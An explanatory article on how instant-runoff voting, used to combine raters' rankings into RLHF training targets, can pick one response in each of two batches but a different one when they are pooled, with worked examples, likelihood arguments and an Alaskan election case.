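# The reinforcement paradox in instant-runoff aggregation of ranked human feedback

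## How are human rankings turned into training targets?

Companies that build language models train them partly on people's judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Raters often disagree, so developers need a way to combine their rankings into one training target, the response (or ordering of responses) that the model learns to prefer for that prompt. One way is to use a voting rule. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), used in public elections in Australia and parts of the United States, repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places until one option wins. Under IRV, an option can win in each of two groups of rankings but lose when the groups are combined, a known defect called the reinforcement paradox. "Reinforcement" here refers to the idea that one group's result should back up the other's, and is unrelated to reinforcement learning, the training technique described below.

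### From comparisons to a trained model

After its first phase of training, a language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic three-step procedure, known as RLHF, for turning such a model into an assistant. First, developers train the model on example questions with good answers until it answers reliably. Second, they have it write two or more responses to the same prompt, ask raters which they prefer, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, modified to read a prompt and a response and return a single number that is higher for the kind of response raters preferred. Third, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning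 algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from where it started.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, usually on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of preferred and rejected responses and adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Either way, the language model shifts towards the responses marked as preferred, which may not be good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the preferred response may be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the alternative the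 rater saw.

Many raters compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Others rank a longer list. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for the field, raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the developers then broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that most methods still reduce richer feedback to pairs, and that many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses of a set. The paper's own method trains directly on a choice of the best response, or of the best few in order, and it outperformed strong pairwise methods on three mid-sized open models.

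Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI judges supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent, but finds that large training operations still use human data. The same counting arithmetic applies whether a ranking comes from a person or a machine.

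### Two places to settle a disagreement

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, divide preference training into two problems. Generalising means predicting how people would judge responses that nobody has shown them, and aggregating means deciding what the group prefers when its members differ. Elections involve only aggregating, since the candidates are fixed and every voter can rank all of them. In preference training, each rater sees a tiny share of the responses, and the result has to cover responses that do not exist yet. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalising, which is reasonable only if raters do not seriously disagree.

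A developer who wants to settle disagreement can do so before training starts. Several people judge the same responses, a rule merges their judgements into one label, and only that label goes into the training data. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose using a voting rule. A jury ranks the responses to a prompt, an explicitly chosen rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the result. This is a position paper and does not test the scheme. Cruder ways of merging judgements are already in use. For NVIDIA's public dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people rate each pair of responses from −3 to 3. They kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the pair if those ratings spanned more than two points, and otherwise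 rounded their average to a whole number.

The alternative is to leave the disagreement in the data. Every comparison enters training as its own example, even if it contradicts others, and the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data, is summed over all of them. Suppose 13 raters prefer response C to response B and eight prefer B to C. The loss has 21 terms for this pair, 13 pushing C's score up relative to B's and eight pushing it down, and the scores settle where the pushes balance. Summing the terms combines the raters' preferences as a voting rule would, although nobody has chosen one. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation, and Dai and Fleisig cite earlier work that identifies it with the Borda count, one of the rules in the example that follows.

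Where the rankings are combined affects how much information about disagreement is preserved. A voting rule that outputs only a winner or an ordering gives the same label for a 13–8 split as for a unanimous 21–0 vote, whereas a loss that sums over comparisons can differ between the two.

### One set of rankings, four counts

Suppose 21 raters rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The numbers below come from an election in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

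| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

The simplest rule, known in voting theory as plurality, counts only first-place rankings. Response A has eight, B has seven and C has six, so A wins, even though 13 of the 21 raters put it last.

IRV also starts from first places but proceeds in rounds, as McCune and Wilson (2025) describe in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*. If more than half of the raters rank an option first, it wins. Otherwise, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and each ranking that had it on top now counts for the next remaining option. The count then repeats. With 21 raters, a majority is 11, and no response has that many in the first round. C has the fewest, six, so it drops out. All six of its supporters rank B second, so B rises to 13 against A's eight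 and wins.

IRV can produce a complete ordering as well as a winner. C was eliminated first and A second, so reversing the elimination order gives B, A, C. In elections, voters may rank only some of the options, and a ballot is no longer counted once every option it ranks has been eliminated.

The Borda count gives points by position. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. C gets 12 points from its six first places and 14 from its 14 second places, for a total of 26. B gets 21 and A gets 16, so C wins. Any rule that gives fixed points for each position and adds them up is a scoring rule. The first-place count is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for the rest.

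A different approach is to compare the options two at a time. Raters rank C above A by 13 to 8, and C above B also by 13 to 8. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons.

The same 21 raters therefore choose A, B or C, depending on the counting method. IRV eliminates C, the Condorcet winner, in the first round because few raters ranked it first, even though all but one ranked it first or second. This puts C last in the IRV ordering. A developer who used that ordering as a training target would teach the model to prefer A to C, although 13 of the 21 raters preferred C to A.

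A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people ranking three options: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. B wins the first-place count with nine votes. IRV eliminates C and then elects A by 12 to 11, while the Borda count elects C with 25 points to B's 24. With only two options, all of these rules reduce to simple majority and cannot disagree, which matters because much of the field's work uses pairs.

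### Why the rankings come in batches

Developers rarely receive all their feedback at once. Many buy it from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a typical contract as a series of weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend most of the early weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early data than of the later data. A model's output also changes as it trains, and developers prefer comparisons between responses from the current model, so they collect new data after each round of training. Meta, for example, collected preferences for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

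Differences among raters also divide the data into batches. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset by Wang and colleagues. Scale AI recruited the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and another vendor, Translated, recruited those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, work experience in software engineering for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts.

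Scale AI's raters mostly expressed strong preferences, with ratings peaking near −2 and +2, while the merged ratings from Translated's pool clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to express stronger preferences. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. The programming prompts came from the same collection and still drew strong preferences, so the age of the prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The data cannot separate the two causes cleanly, because the two vendors' raters never judged the same prompts.

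Under a scoring rule, a developer can store each batch as one total per response and add the totals later. IRV requires more detail. McCune and Wilson point out that election officials cannot work out the overall IRV winner from the winners in each precinct. The officials have to send the number of ballots with each distinct ranking to a central office and run the count there. Similarly, a developer who stored only the winner of each weekly batch could not work out the IRV winner for all the batches combined.

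Suppose two batches contain rankings of the same responses to the same prompt, perhaps from two vendors or two different weeks. The developer runs IRV on each batch as it arrives, and response A wins both times, so A seems a safe training target. The developer could also have waited and run IRV once on all the rankings together, in a pooled count. Could a different response win the pooled count, even though every rater's ranking stays the same?

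## What is the reinforcement paradox, and why does instant-runoff voting have it?

Instant-runoff voting can choose the same option from each of two batches of rankings, but a different option when the batches are combined. A voting rule satisfies reinforcement if this can never happen. Formally, let *f*(*R*) be the option that rule *f* chooses from a set of rankings *R*, and let *R*₁ + *R*₂ be the combined rankings of two batches. The rule satisfies reinforcement if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *f*(*R*₁ + *R*₂) = *f*(*R*₁). Two batches that violate this implication form a reinforcement paradox.

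Voting theorists also call reinforcement "consistency", and its failure is also known as the multiple-districts paradox because a candidate can win each of two districts but lose when their ballots are counted together. McCune and Wilson also say that a single election demonstrates the paradox if its ballots could be divided into two parts so that the same losing candidate wins both. This condition is easier to satisfy because an analyst can look for such a division after seeing the ballots, whereas a developer's batches are already divided by week or vendor. A set of rankings can therefore allow the paradox even when the actual batches agree with the pooled count.

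McCune and Wilson trace the idea to the economist Peyton Young. In 1974 Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that combines consistency with three other conditions: it treats all options alike, follows the ranking of a lone voter, and produces a general tie when every head-to-head comparison is tied. In 1975 he extended the analysis to scoring rules in general. The mathematician John Smith had published a similar result in 1973. IRV is not a scoring rule, and it lacks consistency.

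McCune and Wilson liken the reinforcement paradox to Simpson's paradox, as do Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in each of two groups reverses when the groups are merged. Suppose 9 of 10 treated patients with a mild illness recover (90%), against 80 of 100 untreated ones (80%). Among severe cases, 30 of 100 treated patients recover (30%), against 2 of 10 untreated (20%). Treated patients do better in each group, but in the merged data only 39 of 110 recover, against 82 of 110 untreated, because most of the treated patients were severe cases. Unlike Simpson's paradox, the reinforcement paradox does not depend on this sort of imbalance and can occur with two batches of the same size.

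### Two wins and a loss

The two batches below each contain 13 rankings of the same three responses. ABC means that a rater puts A first, B second and C third.

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| BAC | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| CAB | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In batch 1, A has four first places, B has six and C has three. None has the seven needed for a majority, so C drops out. All three of C's supporters rank A second, so their votes go to A, which wins seven to six.

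Batch 2 is the same except that B and C have swapped first-place counts. A again has four first places, B has three and C has six. B drops out, its three supporters move to A, and A beats C seven to six.

In the pooled count, A has eight first places, while B and C have nine each. A is therefore eliminated first, even though it won both batches and no rater has changed a ranking. All eight of A's supporters rank B above C, so B wins by 17 to 9.

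The example adapts one by Conitzer and Sandholm. In their version, the four raters in batch 2 who rank A first rank C second, so B and C tie at 13 each after A is eliminated. Here those four raters rank B second, which gives the pooled count a clear winner.

Other measures favour A in the pooled data. A beats both B and C head to head by 17 to 9, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It also wins the Borda count, with 34 points to B's 26 and C's 18. All 26 raters rank A first or second, but IRV ignores a rater's second choice until their first choice has been eliminated, and A is eliminated before any of its 18 second places can count. A developer who trusted the pooled IRV count over the two batch counts would train the model towards B, although nearly two thirds of the raters preferred A to B.

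The batch results are not always right. In one example, the first batch has ten rankings (four ABC, two BAC and four CBA) and the second has 13 (four ABC, six BAC and three CAB). In the first batch, B has only two first places and drops out, and A beats C by six to four. In the second, C drops out, and A beats B by seven to six. When the batches are pooled, A and B have eight first places each and C has seven. C drops out, four of its rankings move to B and three to A, and B wins by 12 to 11.

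B deserves to win that pooled count. It beats A by 12 to 11 and C by 16 to 7, and it leads the Borda count with 28 points to A's 27 and C's 14. The first batch's result is the doubtful one, because IRV eliminated B in the first round even though six of the ten raters preferred B to A and six preferred B to C. A reversal shows that the option with broader support lost in at least one of the three counts, but identifying which one requires looking at the rankings.

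### Agreement on the winner, disagreement on the losers

A survives the first round in both 13-ranking batches because one rival has fewer first places than A's four. That rival is C in batch 1 and B in batch 2, each with three. The rival is eliminated, and its rankings transfer to A. When the batches are pooled, B and C each have nine first places, six from one batch and three from the other. A has only eight, so it is eliminated first.

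The reversal could not have happened if the same response had been eliminated first in both batches. More generally, if two batches produce the same elimination order, the pooled count must produce that order too. Conitzer and Sandholm give a round-by-round argument for this.

Suppose option X has the fewest first places in both batches. Write *n*₁(X) and *n*₂(X) for its first places in each. For any other option Y, *n*₁(X) < *n*₁(Y) and *n*₂(X) < *n*₂(Y). Adding the two inequalities gives

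*n*₁(X) + *n*₂(X) < *n*₁(Y) + *n*₂(Y).

The sums are the first-place totals in the pooled count, so X has the fewest there too and is eliminated first. After X is deleted from every ranking, the pooled rankings are still the two batches combined, so the same reasoning applies to the next option eliminated. Repeating this until one option remains reproduces the whole elimination order, including the winner.

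IRV usually stops as soon as an option has a majority, so a published count may not include a full elimination order. Continuing the eliminations until one option remains completes the order without changing the winner, since an option with more than half the rankings can never have the fewest.

The reinforcement paradox therefore needs two batches that have the same winner but eliminate the other options in different orders. With three options and A winning both batches, B must go out first in one batch and C in the other. This makes a reversal possible but not certain. For example, if each of the 13-ranking batches gets one more ABC ranking, C still goes out first in batch 1 and B in batch 2, and A wins each batch by 8 to 6. In the pooled count, A now has ten first places, and B and C have nine each. Whether B or C goes out first, its nine rankings transfer to A, which wins by 19 to 9.

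It is therefore useful for a developer to record each batch's elimination order as well as its winner. If two batches have the same complete elimination order, the developer knows the pooled result without another count, but if only the winners match, the developer has to count the combined rankings.

### Raters as noisy measurements

Whether a reversal counts as an error depends partly on what a ranking represents. Conitzer and Sandholm, in work first presented in 2005, distinguish two views of voting. On the first, voters want different things and voting is a way to reach a compromise. On the second, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of the truth. HelpSteer3-Preference came close to the second view when it discarded outlying ratings, as one might discard readings from an unreliable instrument.

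Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method for noisy readings, chooses the truth that would make the observed data most probable. Applying it to rankings requires a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible ranking for each possible truth. Every noise model yields a voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm instead start with an existing rule and ask whether any noise model would make it the maximum likelihood estimate. They require raters to err independently and with the same probabilities, because without independence they can construct a suitable noise model for any rule.

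Their Lemma 1 is a test that a rule can fail. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be two batches, and suppose that the same outcome *s* is the most likely truth given either one. In other words, *s* gives the largest value of both *P*(*V*₁ | *s*) and *P*(*V*₂ | *s*). Since raters err independently, the probability of all the rankings together is the product

*P*(*V*₁ + *V*₂ | *s*) = *P*(*V*₁ | *s*) × *P*(*V*₂ | *s*).

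Both factors are largest at the same *s*, so their product is too. A maximum likelihood rule that returns *s* for each batch must therefore return *s* for the pooled rankings. If a rule returns *s* for each batch but something else for the pooled rankings, it is not a maximum likelihood rule under any noise model of this kind.

IRV's choice of winner fails the test because A wins both 13-ranking batches but loses the pooled count. When two independent batches each make A the most likely answer, the combined evidence should favour A more strongly. So if a developer believes that one response is best and that raters are independent, equally reliable judges of which one it is, no assumption about their errors makes the IRV winner the best estimate.

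This argument depends mainly on the batches being independent. The multiplication still works if one vendor's raters are noisier than another's, as long as A is the most likely truth given each batch. But if both vendors' raters share a bias, such as favouring long answers regardless of quality, the second batch partly repeats the errors of the first, and two wins for A are weaker evidence than two independent wins would be. If raters disagree because they want different things from a model, there is no single truth to estimate, and the lemma has no bearing on the choice of rule.

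IRV does better when the outcome is the full ordering. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a noise model under which the reversed elimination order is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking. If the true ranking, from best to worst, is *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₘ, the probability of a rater's ranking is proportional to a product of penalties, with one penalty *k*ᵢ for every option *c*ᵢ that the rater places above all the options that are truly better. Each penalty lies between 0 and 1 and is far smaller than the one before it, so putting the worst option on top is the least likely mistake.

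With three options and a true ranking of ABC, the relative probabilities are as follows. (The factor *k*₁ applies to every ranking, so it cancels out.)

| Rater's ranking | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| ABC or ACB | 1 |
| BAC or BCA | *k*₂ |
| CAB | *k*₃ |
| CBA | *k*₂*k*₃ |

The product of these over all raters has one factor of *k*₃ for each first place that C has, and one factor of *k*₂ for each vote that B has once C is eliminated. Since *k*₃ is so small, the most likely true ranking has as few factors of *k*₃ as possible, so the option with the fewest first places goes at the bottom. Minimizing the factors of *k*₂ then puts the loser of the next round second from bottom, which gives the same order as the IRV count.

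The same model shows what happens in the 26-ranking example. Each entry below is the relative likelihood of a supposed true ranking.

| Supposed truth | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | *k*₂⁶*k*₃³ | *k*₂³*k*₃⁶ | *k*₂⁹*k*₃⁹ |
| ACB | *k*₂³*k*₃⁶ | *k*₂⁶*k*₃³ | *k*₂⁹*k*₃⁹ |
| BCA | *k*₂³*k*₃⁴ | *k*₂⁶*k*₃⁴ | *k*₂⁹*k*₃⁸ |

Suppose *k*₂ is 1/2 and *k*₃ is 1/100. The best explanation of batch 1 is ABC, which is 12.5 times as likely as BCA. But batch 2, where six raters put C first, makes BCA 1,250 times as likely as ABC. When the batches are pooled, BCA is therefore 100 times as likely as ABC. It is also 100 times as likely as ACB, the best explanation of batch 2, and more likely than the three rankings missing from the table. The best explanation of each batch has A on top, but the batches are conflicting evidence about the whole ranking, and the pooled estimate is a third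 ranking that fits both fairly well.

This also explains how IRV can be a maximum likelihood estimate of the ranking but not of the winner. In the noise model, raters' rankings are independent given the whole true ranking. If we know only that A is best, the rankings all still depend on whether B or C is truly worse, so they lack the independence that Lemma 1 requires.

The noise model is hard to believe as a description of real raters, because when the true ranking is ABC, it makes a rater exactly as likely to report ACB as ABC. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are.

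*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) also proves that, whatever the noise model, IRV's ordering is a maximum likelihood estimate only if the number of rankings has an upper limit. In IRV, a difference of one first place in the opening round overrides any number of votes in the next, but a fixed *k*₃ can override only a limited number. With the values above, one factor of *k*₃ outweighs six factors of *k*₂ but not seven, so the noise model and the IRV count would disagree on a large enough batch. Nobody will collect unlimited rankings of one prompt's responses, so for training data the implausible errors are the more serious objection.

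### What ties change

The proof about elimination orders assumed that no round was tied. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) stated in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* that IRV satisfies reinforcement when its output is a ranking, without making that assumption. Lederer (2026) showed in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* that this claim is slightly too strong.

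To handle ties, let *f*(*R*) now be a set of winning rankings. If two options tie for the fewest first places, IRV tries eliminating each one and returns every ranking that results. Full reinforcement requires that whenever two batches share winning rankings, the pooled count returns exactly those: *f*(*R*₁ + *R*₂) = *f*(*R*₁) ∩ *f*(*R*₂). Lederer proves that IRV can break this condition but always satisfies a weaker one, quasi-reinforcement. Quasi-reinforcement requires that if every winning ranking of batch 1 also wins in batch 2, the pooled count returns exactly the winning rankings of batch 1.

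The proof extends the round-by-round argument. In each round, a ranking that wins in both batches eliminates an option that has the fewest first places, or ties for the fewest, in each batch, so the same is true when the batches are combined. A ranking that does not win in batch 1 must at some round eliminate an option with strictly more first places there than another remaining option. Batch 2 cannot offset that difference, because the correct elimination at that round is also correct in batch 2. Lederer credits an unpublished 1996 manuscript by Vincent Merlin with the same observation about IRV and related rules.

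Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia give a 12-ranking example in which full reinforcement fails. Batch 1 has six rankings: two ABC and one each of BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each option has two first places, so any of them can drop out first. If A drops out, B beats C by four to two. If B or C drops out, the remaining two tie at three each. Following every branch gives all possible rankings except CBA. Batch 2 has two ACB rankings in place of the two ABC, and by symmetry it gives all rankings except BCA. Four rankings therefore win in both batches. But the pooled set contains each of the six possible rankings exactly twice, so all six tie and win, including CBA and BCA, which each lost in one batch.

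The two conditions coincide whenever at least one batch has a single winning ranking, and Lederer considers the difference negligible in practice. That seems right for an election with thousands of voters. Response rankings are more prone to ties because there are few raters and, on longer lists, many responses that nobody ranks first. Boehmer and colleagues ran simulations with 100 rankings of ten options. When the rankings were similar, differing from a common ordering on at most 15% of pairs on average, more than half of the IRV rounds involved a tie.

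A developer can keep the guarantee about matching elimination orders by settling every tie with the same fixed list. Suppose the list places X before Y, so X is eliminated whenever the two are tied. If X is eliminated before Y in both batches, X has no more first places than Y in either. Their pooled totals can then be equal only if they were tied in both batches, in which case the list eliminates X again. Drawing lots for each tie loses the guarantee, because X and Y can be tied in both batches and in the pooled count, and the draw for the pooled count may eliminate Y instead.

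## With three options, exactly when can the paradox occur?

Pooling two batches that have the same winner but different elimination orders sometimes changes the winner. For three options, McCune and Wilson show how to tell from the pooled rankings alone whether they can be split into two parts so that an option that loses overall wins both. Their test is a few inequalities in the number of raters who gave each ranking, so a developer can check it without trying any splits.

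### Six counts

Name the options by their pooled results. A is the IRV winner. C is the plurality loser, the option with the fewest first places, which IRV eliminates first. B is the runner-up, which loses to A in the final round. Three options allow six complete rankings, and each has its own count:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *Y*₁ | *Y*₂ | *Z*₁ | *Z*₂ |

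Write *X*, *Y* and *Z* for the first-place totals of A, B and C, so that *X* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and so on. Since C has the fewest first places, *Z* < *X* and *Z* < *Y*. In the final round the CAB rankings pass to A and the CBA rankings to B, so A's winning margin is

*m* = (*X* + *Z*₁) − (*Y* + *Z*₂).

McCune and Wilson do not use this margin, but it makes their conditions easier to read.

### When the runner-up can win both parts

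According to their Proposition 1, B can win both parts of some split if and only if

*Y* > *X* − *Z*₂ + 1 and *Y* > −*X*₁ + *X*₂ + *Z*₁ − *Z*₂ + 1.

The first inequality means that B's first places and the CBA rankings together exceed A's first places by at least two. The second is hard to put into words as it stands, but substituting the margin turns the pair into

*m* ≤ *Z*₁ − 2 and *m* ≤ 2*X*₁ − 2.

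So the number of CAB rankings and twice the number of ABC rankings must each exceed A's final-round margin by at least two.

To see why, suppose B wins both parts. The elimination orders must differ, so A is eliminated first in one part and C in the other. Where C is eliminated first, B beats A by at least one vote. A leads B head to head by *m* overall, so it must lead by at least *m* + 1 in the part where it is eliminated first. But A has fewer first places than B there, so at least *m* + 2 raters in that part must rank C first and A second. This gives the condition on CAB rankings.

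After A is eliminated in that part, B must still beat C. The raters there must therefore favour A over B by at least *m* + 1 and B over C by at least one, so the two margins sum to at least *m* + 2. An ABC ranking adds one to each margin, and so two to the sum. Any other ranking either adds one to one margin and subtracts one from the other, or subtracts one from both, so it never increases the sum. That part must therefore contain at least (*m* + 2)/2 ABC rankings.

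These conditions are also sufficient. The first part can consist of *m* + 2 CAB rankings, half as many ABC rankings (rounded up), and enough B-first rankings to give B exactly one more first place than A. In this part, A is eliminated first, its rankings transfer to B, and B beats C. In the remaining rankings, C is eliminated first and B beats A by one vote.

### Finding a split by elimination

McCune and Wilson give a more mechanical proof, written out for a stricter version of the runner-up paradox in which B wins one part with an outright majority of first places. This version requires *Y* > *X* + 1 and *Y* > −*X*₁ + *X*₂ + *Z* + 1, so B must lead on first places in the pooled count before losing the final round.

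Lower-case letters stand for the unknown number of rankings of each type in part 1, where A goes out first. Part 2 gets the rest. For B to win both parts, four inequalities must hold:

| Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ < *y* | In part 1, A has fewer first places than B |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ < *z* | In part 1, A has fewer first places than C |
| *x*₂ + *z* < *y* + *x*₁ | B then beats C in part 1 |
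| (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*Z* − *z*) < *Y* − *y* | B has a majority in part 2 |

The proof removes the unknowns one at a time, starting with *y*. In whole numbers, *y* must be at least *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1 and at least *x*₂ + *z* − *x*₁ + 1. It can be at most *Y*, and at most *Y* − *X* − *Z* + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *z* − 1. A suitable *y* exists exactly when neither lower bound exceeds either upper bound, which gives four inequalities without *y*. For example, the second lower bound is no greater than the second upper bound when *x*₁ ≥ (*X* − *Y* + *Z* + 2)/2. The same step removes *z*, then *x*₂, then *x*₁. The remaining inequalities involve only the pooled counts, and when *Z* is at least four they reduce to the two conditions for the stricter version.

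Applying the bounds in reverse order produces an actual split. McCune and Wilson's numerical example has *X*₁ = 50, *X*₂ = 50, *Y* = 102, *Z*₁ = 50 and *Z*₂ = 45, and A wins the pooled count by 150 to 147. The last set of bounds allows *x*₁ to be 48, 49 or 50, and they choose 48. Then *x*₂ can be anything from 0 to 46, and they choose 40. These choices force *z* to be 95 and *y* to be 89.

| | A first | B first | C first | Result |
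|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 88 | 89 | 95 | A goes out, B beats C by 137 to 135 |
| Part 2 | 12 | 13 | 0 | B has a majority |

Many other splits of the same rankings work. The margin here is three, so the construction in the previous section needs a first part of only 12 rankings: five CAB, three ABC and four with B first. B wins those 12 and wins the other 285 by 143 to 142, but A wins when all 297 are combined. McCune and Wilson give a similar family of examples in which one part has nine rankings no matter how large the other is. A developer therefore cannot assume that a small late delivery will leave the winner unchanged just because it has the same winner as the data already collected.

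### When the option eliminated first can win both parts

For the plurality loser, Proposition 1 lists four inequalities, all of which must hold.

| Inequality | In words |
|---|---|
| *Z* > *X* − *Y*₂ + 1 | C's first places plus the BCA rankings exceed A's first places by at least two |
| *Z* > *X*₁ − *X*₂ + *Y*₁ − *Y*₂ + 1 | Raters who put C first or second outnumber those who put it last by at least two |
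| *Z* > −*X*₂ + *Y* + 1 | C's first places plus the ACB rankings exceed B's first places by at least two |
| *Z* > (*X* + *Y*)/3 + 1 | C has slightly more than a quarter of all first places |

If C wins both parts, A must go out first in one and B in the other. In the part where A goes out, C has at least one more first place than A. In the part where B goes out, C beats A by at least one vote, after at most *Y*₂ BCA rankings transfer to it. Adding these two requirements gives the first inequality, and swapping A and B gives the third. Adding C's two final-round wins gives the second.

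The fourth holds because C needs more than a quarter of the first places in each part. In the part where A is eliminated, A has fewer first places than C, so the rankings transferred from A leave C with less than double its original total. C still has to beat B, so B must have fewer than twice C's first places. All three options together therefore have fewer than four times C's first places, so C has more than a quarter.

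Because the counts are whole numbers, this argument shows that *Z* must be at least (*X* + *Y*)/3 + 2, which is slightly stronger than the result McCune and Wilson state. Suppose ten raters rank ACB, nine BCA and eight CAB. All four inequalities in the table hold, but no split lets C win both parts, because C would need at least 8⅓ first places. The difference between the two results is less than one ranking, which is irrelevant to an election with thousands of voters but could matter for a prompt with a couple of dozen raters. A developer checking such small counts should use the stronger version.

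The pooled counts of the earlier 26-ranking example (eight ABC, nine BAC and nine CAB) satisfy the plurality-loser conditions. Response B won the pooled count, C was the runner-up, and A, which had won both batches, was the plurality loser. Reassigning the letters by result gives *X*₂ = 9, *Y*₂ = 9 and *Z*₁ = 8, with the other three counts zero. The conditions become 8 > 1, 8 > −17, 8 > 1 and 8 > 7, and the stronger version of the last one, 8 ≥ 8, holds with equality.

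The runner-up conditions become 9 > 10 and 9 > 18, and both fail. The second had to fail because *X*₁ is zero when no rater puts response A last. The same happens whenever everyone regards the plurality loser as an acceptable compromise. In an example from McCune and Wilson with almost 3,000 voters, the centrist candidate is the plurality loser and can win both parts of a split, but the runner-up cannot.

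### Incomplete rankings and an Alaskan election

McCune and Wilson's Proposition 2 extends the conditions to incomplete rankings. With three options, a ranking that lists two implies the third, so only rankings that list a single option need separate counts: *X*₃, *Y*₃ and *Z*₃. The first-place totals now include these counts, and the four plurality-loser inequalities are otherwise unchanged. For the runner-up, the margin must still be at least two less than *Z*₁, and must now be at least two less than 2*X*₁ + *X*₃. An A-only ranking contributes half as much as an ABC ranking because it drops out of the count when A is eliminated, helping neither B nor C. The proposition also lists a third runner-up inequality, which follows from the first because the runner-up always has more first places than the plurality loser.

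In the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E, both losing candidates meet their conditions. Cathy Giessel and Roger Holland, both Republicans, ran against Roselynn Cacy, a Democrat. Cacy was eliminated first, 14 votes behind Holland, and asked for a recount (Anchorage Daily News, *Recount in Anchorage state Senate race reaffirms Republican Cathy Giessel as winner*, 2022). After the recount, Giessel had 5,651 first-place votes, Holland 5,534 and Cacy 5,520 (Alaska Division of Elections, *Senate District E*, 2022). McCune and Wilson's ballot data differ from the official totals by at most three votes per candidate. In their data, 45% of the 16,709 ballots ranked only one candidate.

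Giessel beat Holland by 1,930 votes in the final round. That is less than the 2,230 ballots that ranked Cacy first and Giessel second, so Holland meets the runner-up conditions. Cacy meets all four of the plurality-loser conditions. McCune and Wilson give a split for each of them:

| Ballots | Cacy first | Giessel first | Holland first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883 to 5,953 |
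| Holland's split, part 1 | 486 | 624 | 504 | Holland beats Giessel, 737 to 735 |
| Holland's split, part 2 | 5,035 | 5,029 | 5,031 | Holland beats Cacy, 6,887 to 6,337 |
| Cacy's split, part 1 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 2,650 | Cacy beats Holland, 3,350 to 2,850 |
| Cacy's split, part 2 | 3,471 | 3,653 | 2,885 | Cacy beats Giessel, 3,701 to 3,678 |

Neither split gives Holland or Cacy much reason to complain. McCune and Wilson know of nothing that the voters in any part have in common, and Cacy's split puts 2,580 of the 2,605 Holland–Giessel–Cacy ballots on one side. Giessel also had the most first-place votes and would have beaten Cacy head to head by 8,258 to 5,762. A candidate who won among both urban and rural voters but lost overall would have more reason to complain. Similarly, a developer should care more about a split between two vendors than about one that a computer can find among anonymous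 rankings.

### How much support each option needs

No split of the raters can produce a paradox if more than half of them rank the same option, A, first. A must then have more than half of the first places in at least one part, because otherwise it would have at most half overall. A wins that part, so no other option can win both. This argument holds for any number of options. Developers can therefore rule out the paradox without checking the other conditions if one response has more than half of the pooled first places.

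Without a majority option, the option that wins both parts must still have at least 25% of the pooled first places. For the plurality loser, this follows from the fourth inequality. For the runner-up, it follows from the majority test, because A must have less than half of the first places and B has more of the rest than C. McCune and Wilson prove that neither minimum can be raised. Suppose 498 raters rank ABC, 252 BAC, 3 CAB and 248 CBA. After C is eliminated, A wins by 501 to 500, and B meets both runner-up conditions with 25.2% of the first places.

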